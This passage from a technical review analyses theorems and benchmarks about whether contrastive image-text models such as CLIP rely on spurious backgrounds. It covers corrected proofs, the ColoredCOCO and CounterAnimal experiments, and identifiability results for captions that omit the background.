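However, $\mu$ measures how large the background feature is in the linear encoder's input, not how much of the image the background covers. In a deep network, this would depend on how strongly the lower layers respond to grass, and a network could respond weakly to a large green area or strongly to a small one. Neither group of researchers estimates $\mu$ for real photographs.

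### One formula for both theorems

The cross-covariance matrix for this model is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1+\sigma^2 & \mu(2p-1)\\ \mu(2p-1) & \mu^2+\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2\end{pmatrix},$$

where $p$ is the share of agreement examples in training and $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$ is the spread of the background feature. With the usual cow prompt $(1,0)$, an image scores

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{core}}+\mu(2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}}.$$

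In a picture of a cow on sand, $z_{\text{spu}}$ averages $-\mu$, so the background lowers the score by $\mu^2(2p-1)$ on average. The strength counts twice because a strong background in the training images earns a large weight, and that weight then multiplies a strong background in the test image. The accuracy on conflict examples is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+\sigma^2-\mu^2(2p-1)}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+\mu^2(2p-1)^2\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}}\right).$$

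Setting $\mu=1$ gives the accuracy in Xue and colleagues' Theorem 4.4. For $\sigma=1$, with $p$ close to 1 and $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$ close to 0, the formula simplifies to $\Phi\big((2-\mu^2)/2\big)$:

| Background strength $\mu$ | Conflict examples | Agreement examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 81.2% |
| 1.41 ($\sqrt2$) | 50.0% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| 1.5 | 45.0% | 98.3% | 71.7% |
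| 2 | 15.9% | 99.9% | 57.9% |

The first row shows the result of Xue and colleagues, and the theorem of Wang and colleagues applies when $\mu$ is 1.5 or more. The two theorems describe the same model with backgrounds of different strengths, so they don't contradict each other. Which one applies to CLIP is an empirical question.

At $\mu=2$, a cow on sand scores $2(1+g)-4$, where $g$ is a standard normal variable. The model recognizes the cow only if $g$ is above 1, so the animal must look more than twice as cow-like as the average cow. At $\mu=1$ the score was $2(1+g)-1$, so the animal only had to look more than half as cow-like as the average cow.

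When nearly all training images are agreement examples, accuracy falls below 50% once $\mu^2$ exceeds $1+\sigma^2$. Variation in the animal still helps, as it did in Case 1, because it raises this threshold. With $\sigma=2$, the background must be 2.24 times as strong as the average animal to push accuracy below 50%, compared with 1.41 times when $\sigma=1$. But however much the animal varies, a strong enough background will still do so. Xue and colleagues point out that their contrastive model never does worse than chance on conflict examples, but this guarantee holds only because they fixed the background's strength at 1.

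### Correcting the algebra

The published proof contains two slips that affect the result. It gives the background a weight of $2\mu p-1$, although the data model implies $\mu(2p-1)$. It also uses −1 instead of $-\mu$ as the average background value for a cow on sand. The numerator in the published theorem is therefore $\sigma^2+2-2\mu p$ instead of $1+\sigma^2-\mu^2(2p-1)$. (A third slip, in the bottom-right entry of the matrix, has no effect because the prompt cancels that entry.)

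The published and corrected formulas agree at $\mu=1$, but at larger $\mu$ the model does worse than Wang and colleagues report. For $\sigma=1$ and $p$ close to 1, accuracy on conflict examples at $\mu=1.5$ is 50% under the published formula and 45.0% under the corrected one. At $\mu=2$, the figures are 30.9% and 15.9%.

Their conclusion survives the correction. The contrastive model fails on most conflict examples if $\mu^2$ is above $1+\sigma^2$, and the published condition implies this, because

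$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2+2}{2}\right)^2=1+\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}.$$

The condition is stricter than necessary. For $\sigma=2$ it requires a strength of 3, although any strength above 2.24 would work. The spurious correlation must also be strong enough. With $\sigma=1$ and $\mu=1.5$, accuracy on conflict examples falls below 50% only if more than about 94.4% of the training images are agreement examples.

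Wang and colleagues also describe the theorem too broadly when they write that CLIP will fail to align objects robustly with their captions once any background feature correlates with the caption. Under the formula, a correlation alone is not enough to cause this failure. At $\mu=1$ the correlation can be almost perfect, and the model still gets 69% of the conflict examples right.

### No supervised classifier in the theorem

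Theorem 1 covers only the contrastive model's errors. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues say their theory shows why the CLIP objective "cannot offer additional robustness", while a heading in their introduction uses the milder "may not". Either claim would require a comparison with supervised learning under the same conditions, which the theorem does not include.

A partial comparison is easy to calculate. Take the supervised classifier from Case 1 that computes the exact training probabilities and memorizes nothing. For $\sigma=1$ and a background that hardly varies, its log-odds for "cow" are

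$$2z_{\text{core}}+a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The strength $\mu$ has dropped out. If the background feature is twice as large, the classifier can halve the feature's weight and make the same predictions. The contrastive model trained with the linearized loss cannot adjust in this way, because the covariances fix its weights.

For a cow on sand, the background subtracts $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ from the supervised score and $\mu^2(2p-1)$ from the contrastive one, while both scores contain the same $2(1+g)$ for the animal. The accuracies on conflict examples are:

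| Agreement examples in training | Supervised, any $\mu$ | Contrastive, $\mu=1$ | Contrastive, $\mu=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46.1% | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| 99% | 9.7% | 69.5% | 16.9% |
| 99.95% | 0.3% | 69.2% | 15.9% |

With the strong background, the contrastive model does worse than the supervised classifier when exceptions are fairly common and better when they are rare. The two perform equally well when about 98% of the training images are agreement examples. For background strengths up to $\sqrt2$, the contrastive model does better at any percentage of agreement examples.

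Theorem 1 assumes that exceptions become vanishingly rare. As in Case 1, the supervised penalty then grows without limit, while the contrastive penalty is capped, at $\mu^2$ in this case. So under the theorem's assumptions, the contrastive model is more accurate on conflict examples than this supervised classifier, although both get most of them wrong. A classifier that can memorize the exceptions would probably do no better than the one in the table, since a larger background feature lets it fit the agreement examples with smaller weights.

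This calculation doesn't support the optimistic reading of CLIP either. An accuracy of 16% on cows standing on sand is of little use, even if a classifier trained on labels would score only 0.3%.

### Objects on coloured backgrounds

To test the theorem, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO from nine classes of object in the COCO photographs. In training, 80% of the images in each class had a background colour specific to that class, and the rest had one of ten other colours. In the shifted test set, each object appeared on the colours of the other eight classes, so every image was a conflict example. A model that used only colour would score about zero, compared with 11% for random guessing.

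They started from two of OpenAI's CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They fine-tuned each model in three ways. The first two used the contrastive loss, one with captions that named only the object ("a photo of" the object) and the other with captions that also named its background colour. In the third, they added a new classifier to the image encoder and trained the whole network on labels.

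| Model and training | In distribution | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no fine-tuning | 69.67% | 68.33% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive, object named | 95.67% | 0.78% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive, object and colour named | 94.11% | 0.22% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 94.44% | 5.33% |
| ViT-B/16, no fine-tuning | 73.11% | 71.22% |
| ViT-B/16, contrastive, object named | 97.89% | 21% |
| ViT-B/16, contrastive, object and colour named | 97.11% | 1.67% |
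| ViT-B/16, supervised | 94.78% | 1.33% |

Before fine-tuning, the colours had almost no effect on either model. Fine-tuning on images with a strong colour cue raised in-distribution accuracy by more than 20 points but eliminated most of the accuracy on the shifted images, regardless of the loss. The contrastive loss therefore does not stop a model from learning a shortcut, even one it did not use before fine-tuning.

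Wang and colleagues say that neither caption style gives any non-trivial robustness beyond supervised fine-tuning. Their ResNet-50 results support this, since both contrastive versions did worse than the supervised one. The ViT-B/16 trained with object names is an exception, keeping 21% against the supervised model's 1.33%. They give one figure per model and chose the training settings by in-distribution accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether that 20-point difference would replicate.

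The captions also make for a poor test of the contrastive loss. Neither style describes how one object differs from another of its class, so the advantage in Case 1 cannot arise. When captions name only the object, they are just labels, and the softmax loss is close to an ordinary classification loss. When they also name the colour, captions within a class differ only in colour, so comparing images of the same class trains the model to recognise the background.

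Xue and colleagues' theorem on caption variation (Case 3) implies little robustness from captions like these, so the failure on ColoredCOCO is compatible with both theorems. ColoredCOCO has only one setting for background strength, so it can't separate them. To do that, researchers could vary the strength, for example by changing how much of the image the coloured area fills, and look for the point where accuracy on conflict examples collapses.

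### Digits with an extra output for colour

Wang and colleagues used a second dataset, MultiColoredMNIST, to rule out the possibility that the contrastive models failed on ColoredCOCO because CLIP's text encoder represented the captions poorly. Each image in it contains only a handwritten digit and a colour. They replaced the text encoder with a code that records both exactly, using a list with a 1 for the digit, a 1 for the colour and zeros everywhere else.

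They used between two and ten classes. For the digits 0 and 1, the colour matched the class in 75% or 90% of the training images, and the digit's shape matched the label in 75% or 90%. One test set had random colours. In another, which reversed the correlation, the colour matched the class in only 10% of the images of 0 and 1. The results for these two digits, from models trained on all ten, were:

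| Shape and colour reliability in training | Random colours, contrastive / supervised | Reversed colours, contrastive / supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 75% | 84.5% / 85.1% | 80.4% / 81.8% |
| 90% and 90% | 73.8% / 75.0% | 48.0% / 52.1% |
| 75% and 75% | 65.3% / 66.0% | 32.3% / 36.4% |
| 75% and 90% | 48.0% / 46.8% | 5.5% / 5.7% |

Across all 24 combinations of settings, the contrastive version averaged 0.8 points higher with random colours and was ahead in 16 combinations. With reversed colours, it averaged 0.4 points lower and was ahead in 8. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The colour's reliability affected the results far more than the choice of method did.

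But the "contrastive" version was a supervised network with an additional output that predicts the colour, not a network trained to match images to captions. Wang and colleagues used it because they argue that, with a perfect caption code, the contrastive loss amounts to two classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour. The part that predicts the digit had the same kind of loss in both versions, so similar results are unsurprising.

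The step from captions to two classification tasks also removes a real difference between the losses. Let $s_d$ be an image's score for digit $d$ and $t_c$ its score for colour $c$, and suppose the batch contains $n_{dc}$ captions with that digit and colour. For an image whose caption has digit $y$ and colour $a$, the image-to-text half of the softmax loss (with a temperature of 1) is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_y+t_a}}{\sum_{d,c}n_{dc}\,e^{s_d+t_c}}.$$

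This separates into a digit loss and a colour loss only if digits and colours are independent in the batch, but MultiColoredMNIST is designed to correlate them.

Suppose 90% of the red images show a 0 and the rest show a 1, and the shape in one red image is illegible. A digit classifier learns to answer "0" for that image with 90% confidence. In the contrastive loss, the caption "0, red" is also nine times as common in the batch as "1, red". If the model scores the two captions equally, the copies of "0, red" already receive 90% of the probability. The model has no reason to score "0, red" any higher, so it doesn't learn to treat the colour as evidence about the digit.

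A perfectly trained model of this kind would therefore recognize digits by shape alone. The linearized loss in Theorem 1 lacks this correction, because its mismatched pairs only subtract averages. CLIP may fall well short of the ideal in practice. On ColoredCOCO, accuracy fell below 2% even though the captions named the colour. The argument requires a caption's score to be the sum of one part for the object and one for the colour, which the perfect code guarantees but CLIP's text encoder does not. MultiColoredMNIST can't show whether the argument holds in practice, because neither of its two training methods used the contrastive loss.

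### Photographs selected by a CLIP model's mistakes

Wang and colleagues' animal photographs form a test set called CounterAnimal. They took 300 to 800 recent photographs of each species from iNaturalist, a wildlife-sighting website, and removed unclear ones. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass and sky. They tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M (400 million image-caption pairs from the web), and kept the species for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each of these species, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

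A ViT-B/16 trained with CLIP's loss on LAION-400M fell from 73.1% accuracy on the easy group to 52.2% on the hard group, a drop of 20.9 points. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels fell from 85.0% to 75.0%, a drop of 10.0 points. Wang and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the belief that CLIP models are more robust than ImageNet classifiers.

Part of the difference comes from CLIP's lower accuracy on the easy group. A CLIP model with the same architecture, trained on the filtered DFN-2B collection, matched the ImageNet model's 85.0% on the easy group and scored 70.6% on the hard group, a drop of 14.4 points. Most of the gap between the drops of 20.9 and 10.0 points therefore disappears when the two models are equally accurate on easy photographs.

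All the CLIP models share an objective, yet their drops range from 30.2 points for the model used in the selection to 6.6 for a much larger one trained on five billion filtered pairs. No ImageNet classifier in the comparison had a drop as small as 6.6 points. Larger models generally lost less. Increasing the unfiltered data from 400 million to two billion pairs reduced the drop of a ViT-B/16 only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Filtering the data helped more. Because the drops vary so much under a single objective, it would be difficult to attribute CLIP's average drop to that objective.

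Wang and colleagues checked whether the hard backgrounds were rare in web data. They searched LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same project, for images of each animal and counted the backgrounds among the 100 best matches. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table. For polar bears, they counted 17 images with snow and one with grass. This supports the view that the CLIP models learned many of these cues from a correlation in the training data.

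Some exceptions suggest other causes. The counts for the Arctic fox were 23 images with snow and 26 with grass, although grass is the hard background. For the ptarmigan, a grouse that lives in cold regions, they were 13 with snow and 15 with grass. Both animals are white in winter and largely brown in summer, so those photographed on grass often look different from those photographed on snow. Lower accuracy on the grass photographs therefore need not mean that the model relied on snow.

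### Selecting by an ImageNet model instead

Wang and colleagues also repeated the selection with an ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, in place of the CLIP model. They call the result CounterAnimal-I. These are the drops from the easy to the hard group, in percentage points, for CLIP and ImageNet models with the same type of image encoder:

| Encoder and CLIP training data | CounterAnimal, CLIP | CounterAnimal, ImageNet | CounterAnimal-I, CLIP | CounterAnimal-I, ImageNet |
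|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 20.9 | 10.0 | 20.5 | 18.4 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 15.5 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |

On CounterAnimal, the ImageNet models had the smaller drop in every row. On CounterAnimal-I, the drops were nearly equal in the first row, and the ImageNet models had the larger drop in the other three. The accuracy of the ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B was 4.4 points below the ImageNet model's on the hard group of CounterAnimal, but 2.1 points above it on the hard group of CounterAnimal-I.

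On each test set, the model that Wang and colleagues used to select the backgrounds has the largest drop, as expected. Choosing the backgrounds on which a model does worst picks up its real shortcuts, but also photographs that happen to be difficult and chance errors, and other models share only some of these. The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Wang and colleagues averaged over OpenAI's 80 prompts instead of using the single prompt from the selection, the selecting model's drop fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points. For two classes, the hyena and the beaver, some other CLIP models did better on the "hard" photographs.

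They also list the chosen backgrounds for nine animals. The easy background is the same in both test sets for eight of the nine, while the hard background differs for seven. Ostriches are easy on bare ground in both, but hard in water for the CLIP model and on rock for the ImageNet model. In these examples, an animal's usual surroundings are mostly easy for both models, but the unusual surroundings that cause mistakes tend to differ between them.

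Choosing test backgrounds based on one model's errors can show that an objective doesn't prevent a failure. Many CLIP models not used in the selection also lost accuracy on CounterAnimal, so contrastive training on web captions does not make a model immune to changes of background. But this kind of selection cannot show that one objective is more robust than another, because the ranking depends on which model's errors were used. A fair comparison of objectives would have to match the training images and choose the test backgrounds without looking at either model's errors.

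The same caution applies to the result in *From What to How* that favoured CLIP over linear classifiers. The paper's test includes 50 known artefacts from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, which looked for them in ImageNet classifiers.

### Newer tests of the background's influence

Later benchmarks are designed to measure the background's effect directly instead of inferring it from a drop in accuracy. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein and colleagues greyed out everything except the animal and cropped the picture around it. For a CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 encoder, this reduced the accuracy gap between the two groups of CounterAnimal by a little less than half, from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

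*Concept Regions Matter* attributes even less to the background. Its method hides one image region at a time from CLIP's encoder and measures how much the similarity to the predicted class falls. It counts an error as background-driven if the regions that matter most lie outside the object. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the proportion attributed to the background was almost the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%.

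This method can miss errors caused by the absence of a familiar background. Suppose a model recognizes polar bears partly by the snow. When a polar bear is on grass, the model may choose another kind of bear because of the animal's shape. The heat map for the wrong answer then highlights the animal, so the method classifies the error as one about the object, even though the model would have recognized the bear on snow. The figures for background-driven errors are therefore better read as a lower limit.

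The same paper introduces COVAR, a test set that changes the background while trying to keep the object the same. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different settings, from beaches to kitchens, which gave 33,000 images. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lost an average of 23.78 points compared with the original photographs. The loss ranged from almost nothing in some classes to more than 50 points in others. Some of the loss may come from flaws in the edited images, but the design avoids choosing backgrounds because a model made mistakes on them.

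They then made further versions of every image, including some with a smaller object, so that the background filled more of the picture. For the same ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the background-driven share of errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. That share also rose in the other 17 models they tested, reaching 50.7% in one. Theorem 1 predicts changes in this direction, because in its formula a larger background value at test time subtracts more from the score even if training remains the same. The loss of accuracy alone would not be evidence for the theorem, since a small object is also harder to see.

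Larger models made fewer errors on COVAR, as they had on CounterAnimal, but the share of those errors driven by the background hardly changed. Among three models trained on two billion LAION pairs, the share was 16.9% for the smallest, 16.4% for the middle one and 17.8% for the largest. Size seems to improve recognition in general without making the remaining errors depend less on the background.

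None of this separates the effect of the contrastive objective from that of the training data, because all 18 models in the COVAR comparison learned from images paired with text. CounterAnimal is still used to test for background bias. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, includes it and interprets the drop in accuracy as evidence that CLIP partly relies on the background.

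## Case 5: captions that leave the background out

The theorems so far give the weight a trained model puts on the cow and on the grass. Identifiability theorems instead assume that hidden causes generate the data and that training is perfect, then prove which causes the model must recover and which it must ignore. For image-text contrastive learning, they suggest that an image encoder will ignore the grass if the captions never mention it. In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, however, leaving the grass out of the captions makes no difference.

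### What the image and the caption share

This line of work began with pairs of images. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proved that training on two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, can isolate what stays the same across the versions (content) from what changes (style). *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to pairs that combine different kinds of data, such as an image and a caption.

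In their model, hidden variables generate both halves of a pair:

$$x_I=f_I(c,s,m_I),\qquad x_T=f_T(c,\tilde s,m_T).$$

The content $c$ is identical in the image $x_I$ and the caption $x_T$. The image has style $s$, and the caption has a version $\tilde s$ in which each style variable may have been changed at random. The variable $m_I$ affects only the image, and $m_T$ affects only the caption. For a photograph of a cow, the animal's shape might be content and its exact colour might be style, since one person writes "brown" where another writes "tan". The camera angle might be part of $m_I$. Style may depend on content, but $m_I$ and $m_T$ are independent of everything else.

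The theorem concerns encoders $g_I$ and $g_T$ that minimize

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|g_I(x_I)-g_T(x_T)\|-\tfrac12\big[H(g_I(x_I))+H(g_T(x_T))\big].$$

The first term is the average distance between the embeddings of a true pair. $H$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly the embeddings spread out. It stops the encoders from mapping everything to one point. All embedding coordinates lie between 0 and 1, so the entropy is at most zero and reaches zero only when the embeddings are spread uniformly.

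Theorem 1 states that at the minimum

$$g_I(x_I)=h_I(c),\qquad g_T(x_T)=h_T(c),$$

where $h_I$ and $h_T$ are invertible functions. The embeddings then contain all of the content and nothing else, although they may mix the content variables together. The theorem assumes the following:

- The functions $f_I$ and $f_T$ are smooth and invertible, so an image determines every hidden variable behind it exactly, and so does a caption.
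- The hidden variables are continuous, and every combination of their values has positive probability density.
- Training uses unlimited data and reaches the lowest possible loss.
- The embedding has exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables.

The main step of the proof starts from encoders that extract the content and spread it uniformly, which have the minimum loss of zero. Any other encoders that reach this minimum must therefore also give the image and caption of every true pair the same embedding. If the image embedding changed with the camera angle, some pairs would no longer match, because the caption contains no information about the angle and its embedding could not change with it. Similarly, the embeddings cannot depend on style, because a random change in the caption's style would change the caption's embedding but not the image's.

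### Predicting the background without using it

Daunhawer and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with five content variables, using a five-dimensional embedding. Each style variable changed with probability 0.75. They trained a separate model to predict the hidden variables from the embeddings and scored it by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing.

Style was sometimes easy to predict, but this doesn't show that the encoders used it. If cows usually stand on grass, one can guess the grass from an embedding that records only the cow. To separate the two explanations, Daunhawer and colleagues trained encoders for longer and then shuffled the content among the test examples, so that it no longer went with the style:

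| Dependence in the simulated data | Content | Style | Style after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Content influences style | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Variables depend on others of the same kind | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

In the second row, the $R^2$ for style fell from 0.87 to 0.03, while the $R^2$ for the newly assigned content stayed at 0.98. The encoders had recorded the content, and style had been predictable only through its relation to the content. An encoder should likewise keep recording the cow when the background changes from grass to sand.

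In the last two rows, the encoders did record some style. Daunhawer and colleagues explain that five content variables which partly repeat each other don't need five dimensions, so the encoders had dimensions left over for style. The theorem's condition on embedding size therefore matters. Nobody knows how many content variables web images and captions share, so nobody can choose the size of CLIP's embedding to match that number.

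They also trained encoders on 125,000 computer-rendered scenes with generated sentences. The sentences gave an object's shape and position correctly and its colour imprecisely. With three or four embedding dimensions, the encoders recorded shape and position well, and with more they also recorded the object's colour. At every embedding size, they mostly discarded the background colour, which the sentences never mentioned. However, the background colour was unrelated to the object, so it wasn't a spurious feature.

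The type of sentence, which had nothing to do with the image, could still be predicted from the text embedding with 48–80% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among the five types. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to discrete variables, which the theorem does not cover. In further simulations with discrete content, the embedding encoded a significant amount of style when each content variable had few possible values, and "cow or camel" has only two.

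### Omitted and misstated features

A background that is correlated with the animal but never appears in the captions does not fit naturally into this model, because image-specific features must be independent of the content, and style does appear in the captions, though unreliably. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this case by allowing any dependence among the features that a caption could describe. They distinguish selection bias, where captions omit certain features, from perturbation bias, where captions sometimes replace a feature's value with a random one. For example, the caption "a red cat" for a large black cat omits the size and misstates the colour.

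Let $R$ be the features that captions always state and never misstate. Theorem 4.1 states that encoders with the lowest loss satisfy

$$g_I(x_I)=g_T(x_T)=h(z_R),$$

where $z_R$ contains the values of those features. If captions omit or randomly misstate every feature whose distribution will change at test time, and always state the others correctly, the embedding depends only on the stable features. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest leaving things out of captions deliberately to make models more robust.

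Under the theorem, a feature that captions misstate 1% of the time drops out as completely as one they misstate 90% of the time. In the linear model, by contrast, wrong captions only scale the weights down in proportion to how often they occur. The theorem also requires the misstatements to be random enough to produce any possible value, so it does not cover systematic errors such as calling every brown cow red.

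The theorem guarantees less about what the encoders keep. Cai and colleagues originally concluded that $h$ was invertible, as Daunhawer and colleagues had, but a revised version of their paper proves only that it is locally invertible. Slightly different values of the retained features get different embeddings, but values that are far apart may share one. In their example, two retained features, $u_1$ and $u_2$, are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. An encoder can give $(u_1,u_2)$ and $(u_1,u_2+\tfrac12)$ the same embedding and still reach the minimum. If $u_2$ were below one half for camels and above it for cows, this embedding would carry no information about the class.

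The example also invalidates the last step of Daunhawer and colleagues' proof. The proof still shows that the encoders ignore omitted features, the result that matters most for spurious features. In both groups' simulations, trained networks recovered the retained features almost perfectly, so training doesn't seem to produce such solutions in practice.

$L$ also differs from the softmax loss that CLIP minimizes. Cai and colleagues show that the softmax loss does not turn into $L$ even for very large batches, and the two need not have the same minimum. One example is an embedding with one coordinate between 0 and 1, a temperature of 1 and squared distance as the measure of dissimilarity. If all true pairs match exactly, their limiting formula gives a softmax loss of about −0.15 for a uniform spread (after subtracting the logarithm of the batch size). Two tight clusters, with half the pairs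 near 0 and half near 1, give a lower loss of −0.38, so the uniform spread that the theorem requires does not minimize the softmax loss here.

### Can the encoder still use the grass?

Suppose each caption is just "cow" or "camel", and 95% of the animals appear against their usual background. The background then helps predict the caption, so it seems the encoder should use it.

Let the text encoder map "cow" to 1 and "camel" to −1. (Two-valued features break the continuity assumption but keep the arithmetic simple.) Shape alone determines the caption, so an image encoder that uses shape matches every caption, and its average distance is 0. An encoder that uses background is wrong for 5% of the images, each by a distance of 2, so its average is 0.1. Both encoders place half the images at each value, so their spread is the same and the encoder that uses shape has the lower loss.

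This holds however strongly the background depends on the animal, provided some exceptions exist. With one exception in 2,001 images, the penalty for going by background is only 0.001, and with no exceptions it is zero. The theorem's assumption of positive density guarantees that the background varies for each shape, but does not require shape and background to be independent. The guarantee covers only combinations that can occur in training, so if no cow ever stands on sand there, it does not apply to the embedding of a cow on sand.

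Invertibility matters just as much. Suppose 10% of the animals are too far away to make out. An encoder that uses only shape has to place those images between −1 and 1, at an average distance of 1 from their captions, which adds 0.1 to the overall average. An encoder that uses the background for those images adds only $0.1\times0.05\times2=0.01$. Using the grass therefore lowers the average distance, even though no caption mentions it. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every image reveals the animal's shape exactly and that this shape determines what the caption says.

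This assumption fails in the data model of Case 1 when captions give only the class, because some cows in that model look more like camels than cows. A model that learned the exact probability of each word would rely on the background as heavily as the supervised classifier in Case 1 that computes the training probabilities.

### What Cai and colleagues tested

Cai and colleagues ran simulations with ten features that captions could describe. In one, the captions omitted two features, randomly misstated two and always gave the other six correctly. When the features were independent, a nonlinear model predicted those six from the image embedding with an $R^2$ of at least 0.96, and the other four with an $R^2$ of at most 0.01. When the features depended on each other, the $R^2$ was 0.64 for both omitted features and 0.57 and 0.68 for the misstated ones.

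The theorem allows this, since one can guess an omitted feature from the remaining ones. But these scores come from data in which the omitted features still depend on the remaining ones, so they can't show whether the encoders also used the omitted features directly. The shuffling test of Daunhawer and colleagues would have shown whether they did.

Extra embedding dimensions made only a limited difference. When captions described three features and the embedding had five dimensions, the omitted features had an $R^2$ of at most 0.04 if all features were independent, and between 0.10 and 0.43 if they were dependent. Cai and colleagues think the extra dimensions tend to encode noise.

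They also tested classification under a distribution shift. The label depended on the first five features, and the shift gave the ninth and tenth many extreme values. Suitable omissions or misstatements in the captions improved accuracy. This supports the general idea, but the shift stretched the features' values rather than reversing their relation to the class. An encoder that records the ninth feature could fail simply because the new values lie far outside its training range.

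The real photographs came from MPI3D-Complex, a set of 460,800 small pictures in which colour, shape, size, camera height and background colour vary independently. When the generated captions left out the background colour, or replaced it at random 90% of the time, a classifier could recover little of it from the image embedding. In rendered scenes whose features depended on each other, an object's colour remained partly predictable when the captions gave its shape and horizontal position, because the colour depended on the position.

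None of these experiments trains models on data that strongly links objects to backgrounds and then tests classification with the link broken. The closest test for CLIP is ColoredCOCO from Case 4, where fine-tuned models lost most of their accuracy on the shifted colours even though their training captions named only the object. The theorem would predict this failure only if the training data never showed an object on another class's colour, or if the models were far from the theorem's ideal minimum.

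### Captions that mention the grass sometimes

The theorem assumes that every caption omits the same features, but web captions vary in what they omit. Cai and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for 146 concepts and found that the average object term appeared in 1.63% of them and the average colour term in 2.16%. These rates don't measure how often captions omit something visible, because most images don't contain any given object. Cai and colleagues leave random omission as an open problem.

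CLIP's embedding may include the background even when only some captions mention it. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that, without a tight limit on embedding size, contrastive learning can encode any feature that images and captions share, even if they share it unreliably. The argument from exact matching seems to imply the opposite. If the same picture might come with "a cow" or "a cow on grass", its embedding can match both captions only if the two captions have the same embedding, which would have to leave out the grass. But by this reasoning, a perfectly trained model would keep only what every caption states, which is close to nothing for web captions. CLIP evidently keeps much more, since it can recognize thousands of kinds of object.

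Newer work relaxes the fixed pattern in other ways. *MoVA* (2026), which matches long videos with text, learns masks that select the part of an embedding a text describes. It proves that the selected part of the text embedding does not depend on irrelevant variation in the text and is locally invertible. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) covers causes shared by any subset of several data types. With further assumptions about how sparsely the causes influence each other, it proves that a model can recover each cause separately rather than mixed with the others. *TIB* (2026) pairs each image with an accurate caption, one with an omission and one with an error, to test methods for explaining a model's outputs. A similar dataset could test robustness if the omitted feature were a spurious background.

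### Describe the cow, leave out the grass

Xue and colleagues recommend captions that describe the core feature in detail (Case 3), and Cai and colleagues recommend leaving out the spurious feature. A caption such as "a shaggy brown cow with short horns" does both.

The 20 cows and camels from the linear model show how the two recommendations work together. Let the captions leave out the background and give either the animal's exact core feature or only its class, as 1 or −1. The linearized contrastive loss sets the image weights to covariances. For comparison, one can choose the linear weights that bring the image's score as close as possible to the caption's value, measured by squared distance, which resembles the exact matching in the identifiability theorems:

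| Caption gives | Training criterion | Weights, animal and background | Score of a faint cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact core feature | Linearized loss | 1.25 and 0.6 | 0.025 |
| Exact core feature | Squared distance | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Class only | Linearized loss | 1 and 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Class only | Squared distance | 0.72 and 0.17 | 0.19 |

Under the linearized loss, the background keeps its weight of 0.6 although no caption mentions it. Squared distance accounts for the overlap between the two image features, and it gives the background no weight when the caption describes the animal exactly. If the caption gives only the class, a linear encoder again uses some of the background. A nonlinear encoder could avoid this, since the sign of the core feature determines the class in all 20 pictures. Detail about the cow therefore helps under both criteria, while omitting the grass helps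 only if the loss rewards close matches and not just covariance.

The theories make different predictions about details that appear in only some captions. In the linear model, describing the animal's exact look in only half the captions improves accuracy on conflict examples (Case 3). Under exact matching, the embedding would lose a detail that half the captions omit. The linear model's prediction is more plausible for CLIP, whose loss tolerates imperfect matches.

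They also disagree about whether captions should mention background objects. Xue and colleagues' second data model requires captions of wolf pictures to mention bare trees. For a wolf classifier, Cai and colleagues would advise leaving the trees out, because they are a spurious feature of wolves. But trees are a core feature of pictures labelled "tree", so omitting them from every caption would prevent the model from learning that class.

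One solution is to name trees in every caption and never mention leaf colour. The linear model still has the tree mentions it needs, and omitting colour does not hurt it when the prompt is neutral. Under exact matching, the colour disappears from the embedding. This works only if no other class depends on leaf colour. Cai and colleagues accept such a trade-off and recommend complete, accurate captions for general-purpose models and selective ones for known shifts. CLIP is a general-purpose model, so it is hard to name a feature that its captions should always omit.

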